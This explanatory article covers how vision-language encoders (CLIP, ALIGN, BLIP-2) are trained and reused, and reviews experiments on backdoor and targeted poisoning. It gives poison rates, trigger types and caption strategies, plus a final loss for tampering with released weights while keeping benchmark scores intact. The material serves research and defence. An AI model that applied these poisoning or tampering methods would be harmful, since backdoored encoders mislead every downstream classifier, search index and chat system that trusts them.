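# CLIP, ALIGN and BLIP-2 as Feature Extractors and Their Vulnerability to Backdoor Poisoning

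## What the encoders do and what a backdoor is

A vision-language encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a photograph and a sentence describing it have similar embeddings. The best-known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. Google published a similar encoder, ALIGN, the same year. Both learned from images and captions already on the web. BLIP-2, which Salesforce Research published in 2023, instead connects an already trained image encoder of the CLIP kind to an already trained language model, so that the language model can answer questions about images.

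Most people who use such an encoder download it instead of training one. They keep its weights frozen (unchanged) and feed its embeddings into another system, such as a classifier, a search index or a chat model. Any error in the embeddings then passes into that system. A backdoor is a hidden error that an attacker introduces deliberately. It makes any image containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger, produce the output the attacker wants, while ordinary images still produce the correct output.

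### How CLIP and ALIGN learn

CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), learns by predicting which caption belongs to which image. Radford, Kim and colleagues first trained a network to write captions, but abandoned this because it was too slow. That network learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet (the standard benchmark of photographs sorted by hand into 1,000 classes) three times more slowly than a model that only predicted which words the caption contained, in any order. Switching from word prediction to the easier task of matching captions to images made learning another four times as efficient.

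Each training step uses a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. A linear layer maps both kinds of vector to the same dimension, and normalisation scales them to unit length, so the dot product of an image vector $x_i$ and a caption vector $y_j$ is their cosine similarity. The similarities form an $N \times N$ grid with the true pairs on the diagonal. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each grid had about a billion cells.

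The contrastive loss treats every row of the grid as a multiple-choice question (which of these captions goes with this image?) and every column as the reverse question:

$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i^\top y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i^\top y_j/\tau)}$$

$$L_{\text{text}\to\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(y_i^\top x_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(y_i^\top x_j/\tau)}$$

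CLIP minimises the average of the two losses. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) described ALIGN, which minimises their sum. The sum is twice the average, so both have their minimum in the same place. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a small lead in similarity counts. Both systems learn $\tau$ along with their other parameters, and CLIP's started at 0.07.

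A batch of two pairs is enough to see the arithmetic. Take a photo of a dog and a photo of a cat with their captions, a temperature of 0.1, and these similarities:

| | caption "a dog" | caption "a cat" |
|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| cat photo | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Dividing by 0.1 turns the top row into 5 and 3, so the probability of the dog photo's own caption is $e^5/(e^5+e^3) = 0.881$, and the loss for that row is $-\log 0.881 = 0.127$. The cat photo's row becomes 2 and 6, which gives a probability of 0.982 and a loss of 0.018. The average loss over the rows is 0.073. The first column compares 5 with 2 and the second compares 6 with 3, so the correct match in each has a probability of 0.953 and a loss of 0.049. The CLIP loss is the mean of the row and column averages, about 0.061.

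Now suppose someone swaps the captions. The similarities stay the same, but the "true" pairs are now the cells with 0.3 and 0.2, so the same calculation gives a loss of 3.061, about fifty times as much. To reduce the loss, training will strongly pull the dog photo's embedding toward that of "a cat". The loss compares captions with pictures only through the two encoders, and training changes both. An attacker who can write captions can therefore teach the encoders false associations.

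The attacker needs training to change the image encoder, but the loss also falls if the *caption's* embedding moves towards the picture's, which leaves the image encoder as it was. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, therefore use many different captions for the same target, since shifting the embedding of one kind of image is easier than shifting those of dozens of sentences.

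### Where the pairs come from

OpenAI built CLIP's dataset of 400 million image-text pairs from publicly available web sources. It drew up 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept pairs whose text contained one of the queries, up to 20,000 pairs per query. OpenAI released CLIP's code and trained weights but not the dataset.

ALIGN's team was less selective. They collected images with their alt-text, the short description a web page attaches to a picture, and ended up with 1.8 billion English pairs. Their filters removed pornography, very small or elongated images, texts of fewer than three or more than twenty words, texts with rare words or strings, and any text shared by more than ten images (typically junk such as "1920x1080"). Jia and colleagues also measured the effect of this light filtering. A model trained on three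 million of their pairs performed much worse than one trained on the three million carefully cleaned pairs of Conceptual Captions, an older Google dataset, but a model trained on twelve million of their pairs performed better. If four times as much raw data makes up for the missing cleaning, and raw data costs almost nothing, there is little commercial reason to clean.

The remaining filters are meant to catch noisy data. Carlini and Terzis observe that none of them is a security measure, and that an attacker can get past a duplicate check by adding faint random noise to an image or changing a few words of a caption. They also stress that no human looks at the pairs before training.

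### BLIP-2 and its borrowed encoder

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) aims to reduce the cost of training a large vision-language model end to end. It takes an image encoder and a language model that others have trained, freezes both, and trains only a small module connecting them, the Querying Transformer or Q-Former, which has 188 million parameters.

The CLIP encoder used in BLIP-2, ViT-L/14, splits an image into 256 patches and outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, one for each patch and one for the whole image. The Q-Former uses 32 learned vectors, called queries, to extract information from this output through attention. It returns 32 vectors of 768 numbers, less than a tenth of the encoder's output. In the first of two training stages, the Q-Former learns from image-caption pairs with three objectives at once: a contrastive loss like the one described above, generating the caption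 from the 32 vectors alone, and judging whether a caption and an image match. In the second stage, a linear layer converts the 32 vectors to the width of the language model's word embeddings. The language model receives them as a prefix to the user's text and generates its answer from both.

BLIP-2 takes its features from the encoder's second-to-last layer because Li and colleagues found that removing the last layer gave slightly better results. CLIP's loss acts on the final embedding, which is also what CLIP uses to classify images. An attacker who has manipulated that embedding has therefore not necessarily manipulated the features that BLIP-2 uses.

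Li and colleagues trained the Q-Former on 129 million images, 115 million of them from LAION-400M, a public collection of web image-caption pairs, and the rest from five smaller public datasets. For each web image, a captioning model generated ten new captions, CLIP ranked these and the original by how well they matched the image, and the researchers kept the top two. CLIP can also serve as BLIP-2's image encoder, in addition to its role in selecting the training captions.

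BLIP-2's larger, stronger versions use a different image encoder, ViT-g/14 from EVA-CLIP, a family of models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. This encoder is not fully independent of OpenAI's CLIP. In *EVA*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a billion-parameter network on 29.6 million public images without captions. They hid 40% of each image and trained the network to predict the features that OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 computes for the hidden parts. To build EVA-CLIP, they started with EVA as the image encoder and the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, then trained the pair on LAION-400M. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that EVA draws indirectly on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs.

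| Model | What it learned from | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 400 million web pairs | public | not released |
| ALIGN (Google) | 1.8 billion alt-text pairs | no release announced in the paper | private |
| EVA | 29.6 million images, with CLIP's features as the answers | public | public images |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | LAION-400M, starting from EVA | public | public |
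| BLIP-2's Q-Former | 129 million images with original or synthetic captions | public | public datasets |

EVA was trained to copy CLIP's behaviour on one set of images, so a backdoor in CLIP would presumably pass to EVA, and from there to BLIP-2, only if some of those images triggered it. This is a guess based on the training recipe, not a measured result. Anyone who wanted to vouch for all the data behind BLIP-2's image features would have to vouch for OpenAI's unpublished image-text pairs, LAION-400M, and the 129 million images used to train the Q-Former.

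Later models also built on earlier encoders. *EVA-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) initialized its image encoders with EVA weights and its text encoders with weights from OpenAI's CLIP or from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation. Its main training set combined 1.6 billion pairs from LAION-2B with 0.4 billion from COYO-700M, another public web collection. BLIP-2's design is still influential, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook-style account, presents it as a template for connecting frozen components with a small trained module.

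### Why people reuse these encoders, and for what

Carlini and Terzis cite an estimate of several million dollars for labelling ImageNet, which covers only 1,000 classes. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. Through zero-shot classification, it can sort images into classes it has never trained on. A user writes a short description of each class ("A photo of a boxer, a type of pet."), embeds the descriptions, and assigns each image to the class whose description has the nearest embedding. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. ALIGN reached 76.4%.

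A user with labels can train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the frozen embeddings. Radford and colleagues did this on 27 datasets, and CLIP's features beat those of the best ImageNet model on 21 of them. On ImageNet, linear probes on CLIP and ALIGN reached 85.4% and 85.5% accuracy, respectively. Retraining all of ALIGN for ImageNet raised its accuracy to 88.6%, so keeping the encoder frozen lowers accuracy by about three points but avoids nearly all the work.

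Robustness, which people often cite as another reason to use CLIP, is a good reason to use it zero-shot but a much weaker one to put a fully trained probe on top of it. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lose a lot of accuracy on sketches, cartoons or photographs taken in unusual ways, and zero-shot CLIP shrinks that loss by up to 75%. But when Radford and colleagues fitted a linear probe to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points while average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly, and most of the advantage over ordinary classifiers disappeared. The same paper found zero-shot CLIP poor at classifying satellite images, counting objects and spotting tumours in tissue slides.

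Reusing a trained encoder also saves computation. OpenAI's largest Vision Transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. BLIP-2's largest version took less than nine days on a single machine with 16 newer ones, yet it beat Flamingo, a DeepMind model with 54 times as many trainable parameters, by 8.7 points on a standard test of questions about pictures. Li and colleagues also found that replacing CLIP's encoder with the larger one from EVA-CLIP improved the answers whichever language model they attached. Users therefore have a reason to switch to each new encoder as it appears, and each time they trust a new file.

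Search is the most direct use, since text and image embeddings share the same space. Jia and colleagues indexed 160 million images with ALIGN and retrieved them by typed description. They could also add a word's embedding to an image's, so that a photo of black shoes plus "beige" finds similar shoes in beige. Chat models take in images through designs like BLIP-2's. Dataset builders use CLIP to filter web data for training later models, because checking whether a caption fits by its similarity to the image takes little compute.

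Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, raise the security concern with reusing these encoders that many popular multimodal models rely on CLIP-style training with web data that nobody has scrutinised.

### Backdoors, and how to measure them

A trigger can be almost anything that an attacker can add to a picture. Huang and colleagues write the general case as

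$$x' = m \odot \Delta + (1-m) \odot x$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\Delta$ the trigger pattern, $m$ a mask with a value for every pixel, and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. With $m$ equal to 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere, the result is a patch stuck on the picture. With $m$ equal to 0.1 everywhere, it is a faint second image blended over the whole. Carlini and Terzis used a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Other attackers have used reflections, photo filters and physical objects in the scene.

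To plant a backdoor through training data, an attacker adds the trigger to many different images and pairs them with captions that name the target, such as "basketball". The trigger is the only thing the images have in common, so the encoder learns to associate it with basketballs. The attacker can also add the trigger to real pictures of basketballs and keep their original captions, so a reviewer who checks the captions against the pictures finds no errors.

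Targeted poisoning is a narrower attack that uses no trigger. The attacker picks one photograph and plants copies of it with captions that name the target, aiming to make the trained model misclassify only that photograph. This takes fewer planted pairs than a backdoor, but it is much less useful to the attacker, who has to choose the photograph before training.

Both attacks affect classification only indirectly when the target is an encoder. An attacker who poisons an ordinary classifier teaches it the wrong label directly. An encoder has no labels, so the attacker can only shift an input's embedding, which someone else later uses in a classifier. Carlini and Terzis assumed that the attacker had no access to the classifier's training data or method, yet their backdoors worked when planted image-caption pairs made up 0.01% of the encoder's training set.

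The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images from classes other than the target that the model assigns to the target. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. If the target is "basketball", a tester sets aside the 50 basketball images, which would count as successes even without a backdoor, and adds the trigger to the other 49,950. If the model labels 24,975 of them "basketball", the ASR is 50%. A model that guessed at random would have an ASR of 0.1% on ImageNet but 10% on a test with ten classes, so a low ASR on a test with few classes may reflect only chance. Targeted poisoning needs a different measure because there is only one image to misclassify. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and reported the share in which the attack worked. A "40% success rate" for targeted poisoning therefore means that the attack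 worked in 40% of training runs, rather than on 40% of triggered images as it would for a backdoor.

The other measure is clean accuracy, which is accuracy on images without a trigger. Attackers want poisoning to leave clean accuracy unchanged, and it generally does. None of the models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy, so a good benchmark score is not evidence that an encoder is free of backdoors.

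Backdoor attacks differ in what the attacker controls. In *data poisoning*, the attacker controls only some of the training pairs. The model's developer runs the training, and the attacker can neither watch nor adjust it. The attacker is limited mainly by how many pairs they can poison. Carlini and Terzis calculate that matching the poison rates of earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers would require altering about a million images in CLIP's dataset. They consider this unrealistic, so they study attackers who poison 100 to 10,000 times fewer images.

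In *checkpoint tampering*, the attacker alters a trained model's saved weights (a checkpoint) and offers the result for download. Huang and colleagues describe a somewhat wider category in which the attacker may manipulate the training data and the training objective before releasing the model. Such an attacker can choose the loss function, test the backdoor, and try again until it works, without having to hide a few hundred pairs among millions. They do have to get people to download the model from them. ASRs from tampering and poisoning experiments therefore measure different things, even when both are 99%.

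### What "clean" can mean

Papers on defences often begin with a "clean" encoder, and the word covers at least three claims.

One claim, about *source*, is that the file came unaltered from a publisher the user trusts. This is the easiest claim to check, by comparing the file with the publisher's own copy, and it rules out tampering by third parties. It doesn't cover what was in the training data. For example, Huang and colleagues found that the Conceptual Captions dataset contains an unintentional backdoor, a pattern that works like a trigger although nobody seems to have planted it, and that a popular model released by OpenCLIP had learned it in training. A user who downloads that model from OpenCLIP gets exactly the file OpenCLIP meant to publish, but the model still has a working trigger.

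Clean by *behaviour* is the stronger claim that no trigger works on the encoder when someone inserts it into an image, however the rule got there. The OpenCLIP model is not clean in this sense. An encoder can also be clean by behaviour but not by source. Suppose a stranger uploads an unchanged copy of OpenAI's CLIP under another name. The copy is as clean by behaviour as the original, but until somebody compares the files, a user has no grounds for trusting where it came from. One working trigger is enough to show that an encoder is not clean by behaviour, but no number of failed triggers can prove that it is, because the claim covers every possible pattern and a tester can only try some.

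The last sense is relative to a task. Suppose a company buys a set of traffic-sign photos and wants to check whether an attacker has added a yellow square to some of them. It uses a frozen encoder to look for images whose embeddings don't fit their labels. For this task, the encoder only has to be free of a rule about yellow squares, so the OpenCLIP model might work well if its accidental trigger is something else. But if the attacker also poisoned the encoder's training data with the yellow square, the encoder could embed an altered stop sign so that it fits its false label, and the check would miss it.

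## Experiments that poison the training data

Whether an attacker could teach an encoder a rule about yellow squares depends mostly on how many training pairs they would have to plant. Carlini and Terzis first measured this for CLIP-style training. They trained an open-source version of CLIP, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions. For targeted poisoning, they also used 15 million pairs from YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photos. Every model went through its data 30 times in batches of 1,024 pairs. One run took about 100 GPU-hours on the smaller dataset and 600 on the larger, which helps explain why most later studies have stayed at the smaller size.

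### Misdirecting one chosen image

For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis picked a random photo from the Conceptual Captions validation set and a random ImageNet class that the model should wrongly assign to it. They added between 1 and 512 copies of the photo to the training data, each with a caption naming that class. Some captions came from searching the training set for the class name. Others came from the 80 templates that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification, such as "a photo of a basketball". The search can return captions that don't fit the class, since one containing "basketball" may describe a hoop on the side of a house, but most do fit, and the attack still works.

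Three planted copies among 3 million pairs made the zero-shot classifier choose the wrong class 40% of the time. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, in which most training images have no labels, needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a thousand times the share. Carlini and Terzis link their attack's success to memorisation. The photo that the attacker wants misclassified is itself in the training data, so the model only has to memorise it. Neural networks overfit their training data, and contrastive models show a larger gap between training and test performance than ordinary classifiers do.

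The model also has to memorise it by moving the photo's embedding and not the caption's. The loss function shows how varied captions encourage this. For an image vector $x$ with caption vector $y$, the image-to-text loss pushes $x$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(y-\sum_j p_j\,y_j\Big)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model currently gives to caption $j$ in the batch. (This leaves out the scaling to unit length.) The photo moves toward its planted caption and away from the captions it currently matches.

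Suppose the attacker plants a photo of a dog with 30 different basketball captions. One pass through the data pushes the photo's embedding toward basketball captions 30 times, and these pushes mostly add up because the captions have similar embeddings. Each caption is pushed toward the dog only once, and if the attacker copied it from the training set, its original basketball picture also pulls it back in the same pass. If the attacker repeated a single caption 30 times, it would be pushed as often as the photo, and the model could reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding instead. This argument is inferred from the loss, and none of Carlini and Terzis's ablations (experiments that change one factor at a time) compares varied captions with repeated ones.

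### Making any image with a patch misfire

For the backdoor, Carlini and Terzis placed their checkerboard patch in the upper left corner of each planted image and took all the captions from the dataset. They could test several targeted attacks on one model, so 32 models were enough for all the targeted measurements. The design allowed only one backdoor per model, so each poison rate needed its own 32 models, and three rates took about 10,000 GPU-hours. The lowest rate is 0.0005% in the paper's text, but the plot starts at 150 planted pairs, which is 0.005% of 3 million.

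With 300 planted pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the backdoor reached an ASR of 50% in zero-shot classification. The backdoor sometimes failed with a linear probe on the same encoder. The paper's other headline figure, 0.0001%, refers to the three copies of a single photo in the targeted attack, not to the rate needed for a backdoor. The smallest number of pairs that Carlini and Terzis tried for a backdoor was 75, or 0.0025%.

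Training 32 models for every variation would have cost too much, so they switched to a steadier measure that needed only eight. The backdoor z-score compares how similar two random images look to the encoder with and without the patch $b$:

$$z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\langle f(u\oplus b),f(v\oplus b)\rangle-\operatorname{mean}\,\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}{\operatorname{sd}\,\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}$$

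Here $f$ is the image encoder, $u$ and $v$ are random images, and sd is the standard deviation. When 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, two ordinary images had a similarity of about 0.1, while two patched images had a similarity of 0.78. Carlini and Terzis describe the second value as five standard deviations higher than expected.

Their printed formula divides by the variance, which doesn't fit that description. If a difference of 0.68 is five standard deviations, one standard deviation is 0.136 and the variance is 0.0185. Dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37, but the scores they quote run from near 0 to 5.9. The version above divides by the standard deviation and matches their numbers.

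A high z-score means that patched images have clustered together, but the cluster could be far from "basketball". Carlini and Terzis show that two images are much more likely to get the same label as their similarity rises, so the z-score is a reasonable stand-in for ASR when comparing versions of one attack. It is less useful for predicting the ASR itself, since the 0.01% attack had a z-score of about 5 but only half of the patched images received the target label.

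*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi et al., 2023), a paper about removing backdoors from CLIP, measured how far a trigger moves an image's embedding from that of the original, using 500 ImageNet images and a faint blended trigger. The similarity between an image and its triggered copy works out to 0.8 in an unpoisoned model but was 0.19 in the poisoned one, so the trigger had overridden most of what the encoder normally picks up from the image.

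### What makes the backdoor stronger

Whether a fixed corner or random positions work better for the patch depends on how many pairs the attacker can plant. With 75 pairs, always using the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while random positions had almost no effect. Above about 300 pairs, random positions worked much better, and the trigger then worked anywhere in a test image. A patch that is always in one corner is easier to learn from few examples, but the encoder partly learns its position too, so the attack weakens when the patch appears elsewhere.

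With 75 planted pairs, the attack failed with a patch of 2 by 2 pixels, began to work at 4 by 4, and worked significantly better at 16 by 16. Larger patches brought no clear gain. The images measured 224 by 224 pixels, so a 16-by-16 patch covers about half a percent of the picture.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. Models with 5 million parameters were inconsistent, scoring 5.4 in one run and 0.3 in another, while those with 30 million scored between 5.1 and 5.9 in every run. If this trend continues, full-sized encoders should be at least as easy to backdoor, but none were trained in this study.

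### Other triggers and another architecture

Huang and colleagues built a range of poisoned datasets to test a filter for suspicious training pairs, and in doing so produced the broadest comparison of triggers. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, a mid-sized Vision Transformer, with "banana" as the target. Many links in Conceptual Captions had expired, so they had only 2.3 million pairs, 0.01% of which is about 230.

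| Attack | Poison rate | ASR, ResNet-50 | ASR, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% for ResNet-50, 0.1% for ViT | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Patch, original captions kept (clean-label) | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| Photo filter (Nashville) | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Faint Hello Kitty image (Blend) | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Periodic pattern (SIG) | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |
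| Trigger made by an image generator (BLTO) | 0.1% | 98.3% | 13.2% |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 79.5% | 28.5% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 74.7% | 36.2% |
| Targeted poisoning, no trigger | 0.01% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Huang and colleagues took the patch rate for ResNet-50 from Carlini and Terzis and used a coarse grid search to look for the lowest workable rate for the other triggers, so the true minimum could be lower. Bansal and colleagues reached an ASR above 99% with the warp trigger and with a blended one, using 1,500 planted pairs out of 3 million, half the rate in the table. The table has no patch result for the ViT at 0.01%, so it doesn't show that a ViT needs ten times as many planted pairs.

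It also doesn't show that Vision Transformers resist backdoors in general. The warp and the clean-label attack mostly failed on the ViT, but Blend and SIG worked better on it than on the ResNet. The low figure for BLTO may have another cause, since the ViT in that test classified only 6.4% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 15% for the other ViTs. These gaps matter because OpenAI's best CLIP models and the encoders in BLIP-2 are Vision Transformers, while most poisoning experiments use a ResNet-50.

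In the clean-label attack, the attacker can't poison more pairs than there are captions that already mention the target. Bansal and colleagues also tried this attack, using 1,500 banana pictures. The ASR on a ResNet-50 was 83.6%, compared with 99.9% for the same number of patched images with false captions.

The dataset can matter as much as the trigger. At the same 0.1% rate on a ResNet-50, the warp reached 92.3% on Conceptual 12M, a larger Google collection, but only 35.8% on RedCaps, a set of captioned Reddit images. The patch hardly varied, reaching 100% and 96.9% on the same two datasets at a 0.01% rate.

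A trigger can also be placed in the text. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on a million image-caption pairs, including 100 planted pairs that matched pictures of boats with unrelated captions ending in the rare word "zx". Adding "zx" to a search query then brought a picture of a boat to the top of the results 92.7% of the time on Conceptual Captions and 70.6% on YFCC. Text triggers are also practical for an attacker because websites often crop and compress images, which can damage a visual trigger, but usually leave captions unchanged.

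### Why 0.01% gave 50% in one study and 100% in another

Huang and colleagues describe their runs as a successful reproduction of Carlini and Terzis's results, apart from clean accuracy. Yet the same patch at the same rate on the same type of encoder doubled the ASR. Bansal and colleagues came close to 100% with a quarter of the planted pairs. Their training recipes differ in several ways:

| | Carlini and Terzis | Huang and colleagues | Bansal and colleagues |
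|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pairs | 300 of 3 million | about 230 of 2.3 million | 75 of 3 million |
| ASR | 50% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Captions | natural ones from the dataset | templates such as "a photo of a banana" | templates such as "a photo of a banana" |
| Target | random ImageNet class | banana | banana |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW | AdamW |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Passes through the data | 30 | 30 | 64 |
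| Planted pairs seen in total | 9,000 | about 6,900 | 4,800 |

The last row multiplies the number of planted pairs by the number of passes. The more successful attacks exposed the model to less poison in total, so greater exposure can't explain their success.

The captions are a likely cause. In the two more successful studies, the model had trained on patched images paired with the same sentences that zero-shot classification uses, such as "a photo of a banana". A natural caption like "basketball point guard attempts a dunk" puts the patched images near basketball sentences in general, but the test sentence for some other class may still be closer. With template captions, the zero-shot attack can also succeed with less change to the image encoder if training changes the text encoder so that "a photo of a banana" moves toward the patched images.

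Yao and colleagues provide direct evidence that caption wording matters, though they tested targeted poisoning rather than backdoors. They planted 35 captions for each of 24 photos and compared two ways of choosing the captions. Reusing existing captions of the target class succeeded for 15 of the 24 photos (62.5%). Their own method, which picks captions whose background details suit the target and then generates more like them, succeeded for 23 (95.8%).

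Other causes are just as hard to exclude. Carlini and Terzis averaged over 32 models with random targets, and some of those targets will have been hard because many ImageNet classes are rare in web captions. Yao and colleagues found that more than half of the classes had fewer than 30 captions in a collection of a million. "Banana" is common, which is one reason Huang and colleagues chose it. The optimiser could matter too. The GPU-hours that Huang and colleagues report suggest that each of their figures comes from a single run, so we can't tell how much the figures would vary between runs.

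Captions can't explain every disagreement between these studies. Huang and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues both used template captions and the same target, but their ASRs for the warp differ by 15 points, with the lower ASR at the higher poison rate. Four groups of runs, one for each combination of caption type and optimiser, with the target held fixed, would settle much of this. Until someone does that, we can say only that a patch backdoor at a 0.01% poison rate works somewhere between half the time and nearly always.

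### Does the attacker need a share of the data or a number of pairs?

CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and ALIGN on 1.8 billion. If a backdoor needs 0.01% of the data, the attacker has to plant 40,000 pairs for CLIP and 180,000 for ALIGN. If it needs 300 pairs however large the dataset is, they make up only 0.000075% of CLIP's data, and an attacker who controls a few websites might be able to plant that many.

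Carlini and Terzis shrank the dataset to test whether its size affects the attack. With 300 planted pairs, the attack was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it stayed about as strong in datasets of up to 1 million pairs but was weaker at 2 and 3 million. They conclude that once the number of planted pairs passes a threshold, a larger dataset doesn't weaken the attack.

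The results also fit a threshold in the poisoning rate. The 75 pairs still worked at 0.0075% of the data but had weakened by 0.00375%. If only the number of pairs mattered, 75 should have worked equally well at every dataset size. The 300 pairs never fell below 0.01%, so they weren't tested in the range where the smaller attack weakened. The experiment shows that an attack can survive a lot of dilution, but not that 300 pairs would still work in a dataset of 30 million, let alone 400 million.

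Later results change the estimated threshold for a successful attack but don't settle whether it is a number of planted pairs or a share of the dataset. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, 75 pairs out of 3 million gave an ASR of 95.3%, so the rate at which Carlini and Terzis saw the attack weaken is not a general limit. Bansal and colleagues also kept 1,500 planted pairs fixed while the dataset grew from 500,000 to 3 million. The ASR stayed between 98.9% and 99.9%, but 1,500 pairs is so far above the minimum that this test was unlikely to reveal any effect of dilution. Huang and colleagues kept the rate at 0.01% in their runs on Conceptual 12M, so the number of planted pairs grew with the dataset.

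Targeted poisoning, however, suggests that the number of copies needed may grow with the dataset. Three copies among the 3 million examples in Conceptual Captions worked 40% of the time, while 15 copies among 15 million in YFCC worked only 20% of the time. This evidence is weak because each figure comes from 32 trials, giving a standard error of seven to nine points, and the datasets differ in more than size.

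Backdoors probably survive dilution with clean data better than targeted poisoning does. Clean training pairs almost never contain the trigger, so they don't contradict the association between a checkerboard and "basketball". Adding more of them only gives that association more time to weaken between poisoned examples. A targeted photo of a dog, by contrast, resembles many correctly captioned dog photos, and training on each of those moves its embedding back towards "dog". This mechanism is a guess that nobody has tested for CLIP.

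The strongest evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples, regardless of the size of the training set, comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase precedes gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training text included 250 of these documents, but none did with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, about a twentieth of the share for the smallest.

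A larger model learns more from each example, which could have cancelled out the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. They acknowledge that they tested only simple backdoors, that further training on clean text weakened a related backdoor, and that more complex behaviour might need more poisoned documents.

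Applying the number to CLIP requires further extrapolation. A language model learns from a poisoned document by predicting its gibberish word by word, whereas CLIP learns from a planted pair only by comparing it with the rest of the batch. CLIP's batches were also 32 times as large as those in Carlini and Terzis's experiments. In those experiments, with 300 planted pairs in 3 million, about one batch in ten contained a planted pair. With 300 pairs in 400 million and batches of 32,768, it would be about one in 41, and the planted pair would be only one of 32,768 influencing that training step. The small experiments can't show whether that would still be enough.

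Carlini and Terzis's experiments leave other questions open for training at ALIGN's scale. Their models are poor classifiers. Those trained on Conceptual Captions reach 15 to 20% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59.6% for OpenAI's ResNet-50. A stronger encoder might learn a trigger from fewer examples, as their comparison of model sizes suggests, or the rest of the image might have more influence on its output. The number of passes over the data also matters. Each planted pair in their experiments appeared 30 times, and a developer with billions of pairs who makes fewer passes would show the model each one less often.

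The largest published experiment that poisons CLIP's original training appears to be Carlini and Terzis's run on 15 million pairs, which tested only targeted poisoning. Most recent experiments have been smaller. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) again used 3 million pairs because computing power was limited. If training time grows in proportion to the data, training a ResNet-50 on 400 million pairs would take about 13,000 GPU-hours, and 32 such runs would take more than 400,000. Three runs might be enough to detect a strong effect, and Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models for their main experiment, so a large laboratory could run the test.

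Researchers who want a backdoor in a full-scale CLIP model have instead started from OpenAI's released weights. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) used the same numbers for two CLIP Vision Transformers, including a ViT-L/14. In both cases, 0.3% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and the encoder had already been trained on clean pairs.

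## Experiments that alter a finished encoder

Bansal and colleagues put a backdoor into OpenAI's released CLIP by fine-tuning it on image-text pairs, a few of which they had poisoned, and reached an ASR of 94.6%. This attack relied on captions, but an attacker who has the weights can instead train the encoder directly to give triggered images an embedding of their choice.

### A loss with two terms

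Call the original encoder $f$ and the altered copy $f'$. Let $x \oplus b$ be an image $x$ with the trigger $b$ added, $z$ the embedding that the attacker wants triggered images to have, and $s$ the cosine similarity. Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, a recent attack of this kind, build on a loss of this general form:

$$L(f') = -\operatorname{mean}_x\, s\big(f'(x\oplus b),\, z\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\operatorname{mean}_x\, s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

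The first term pulls the embedding of every triggered image towards the target embedding $z$. If $z$ is where the encoder places pictures of trucks, any classifier that recognises trucks from the embeddings will probably label a triggered image as a truck, even if the attacker has never seen that classifier.

The second term keeps the embeddings of ordinary images close to those from the original encoder, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. This keeps benchmark scores near what users expect. It also keeps the altered image encoder compatible with CLIP's unaltered text encoder, so zero-shot classification and text search still work.

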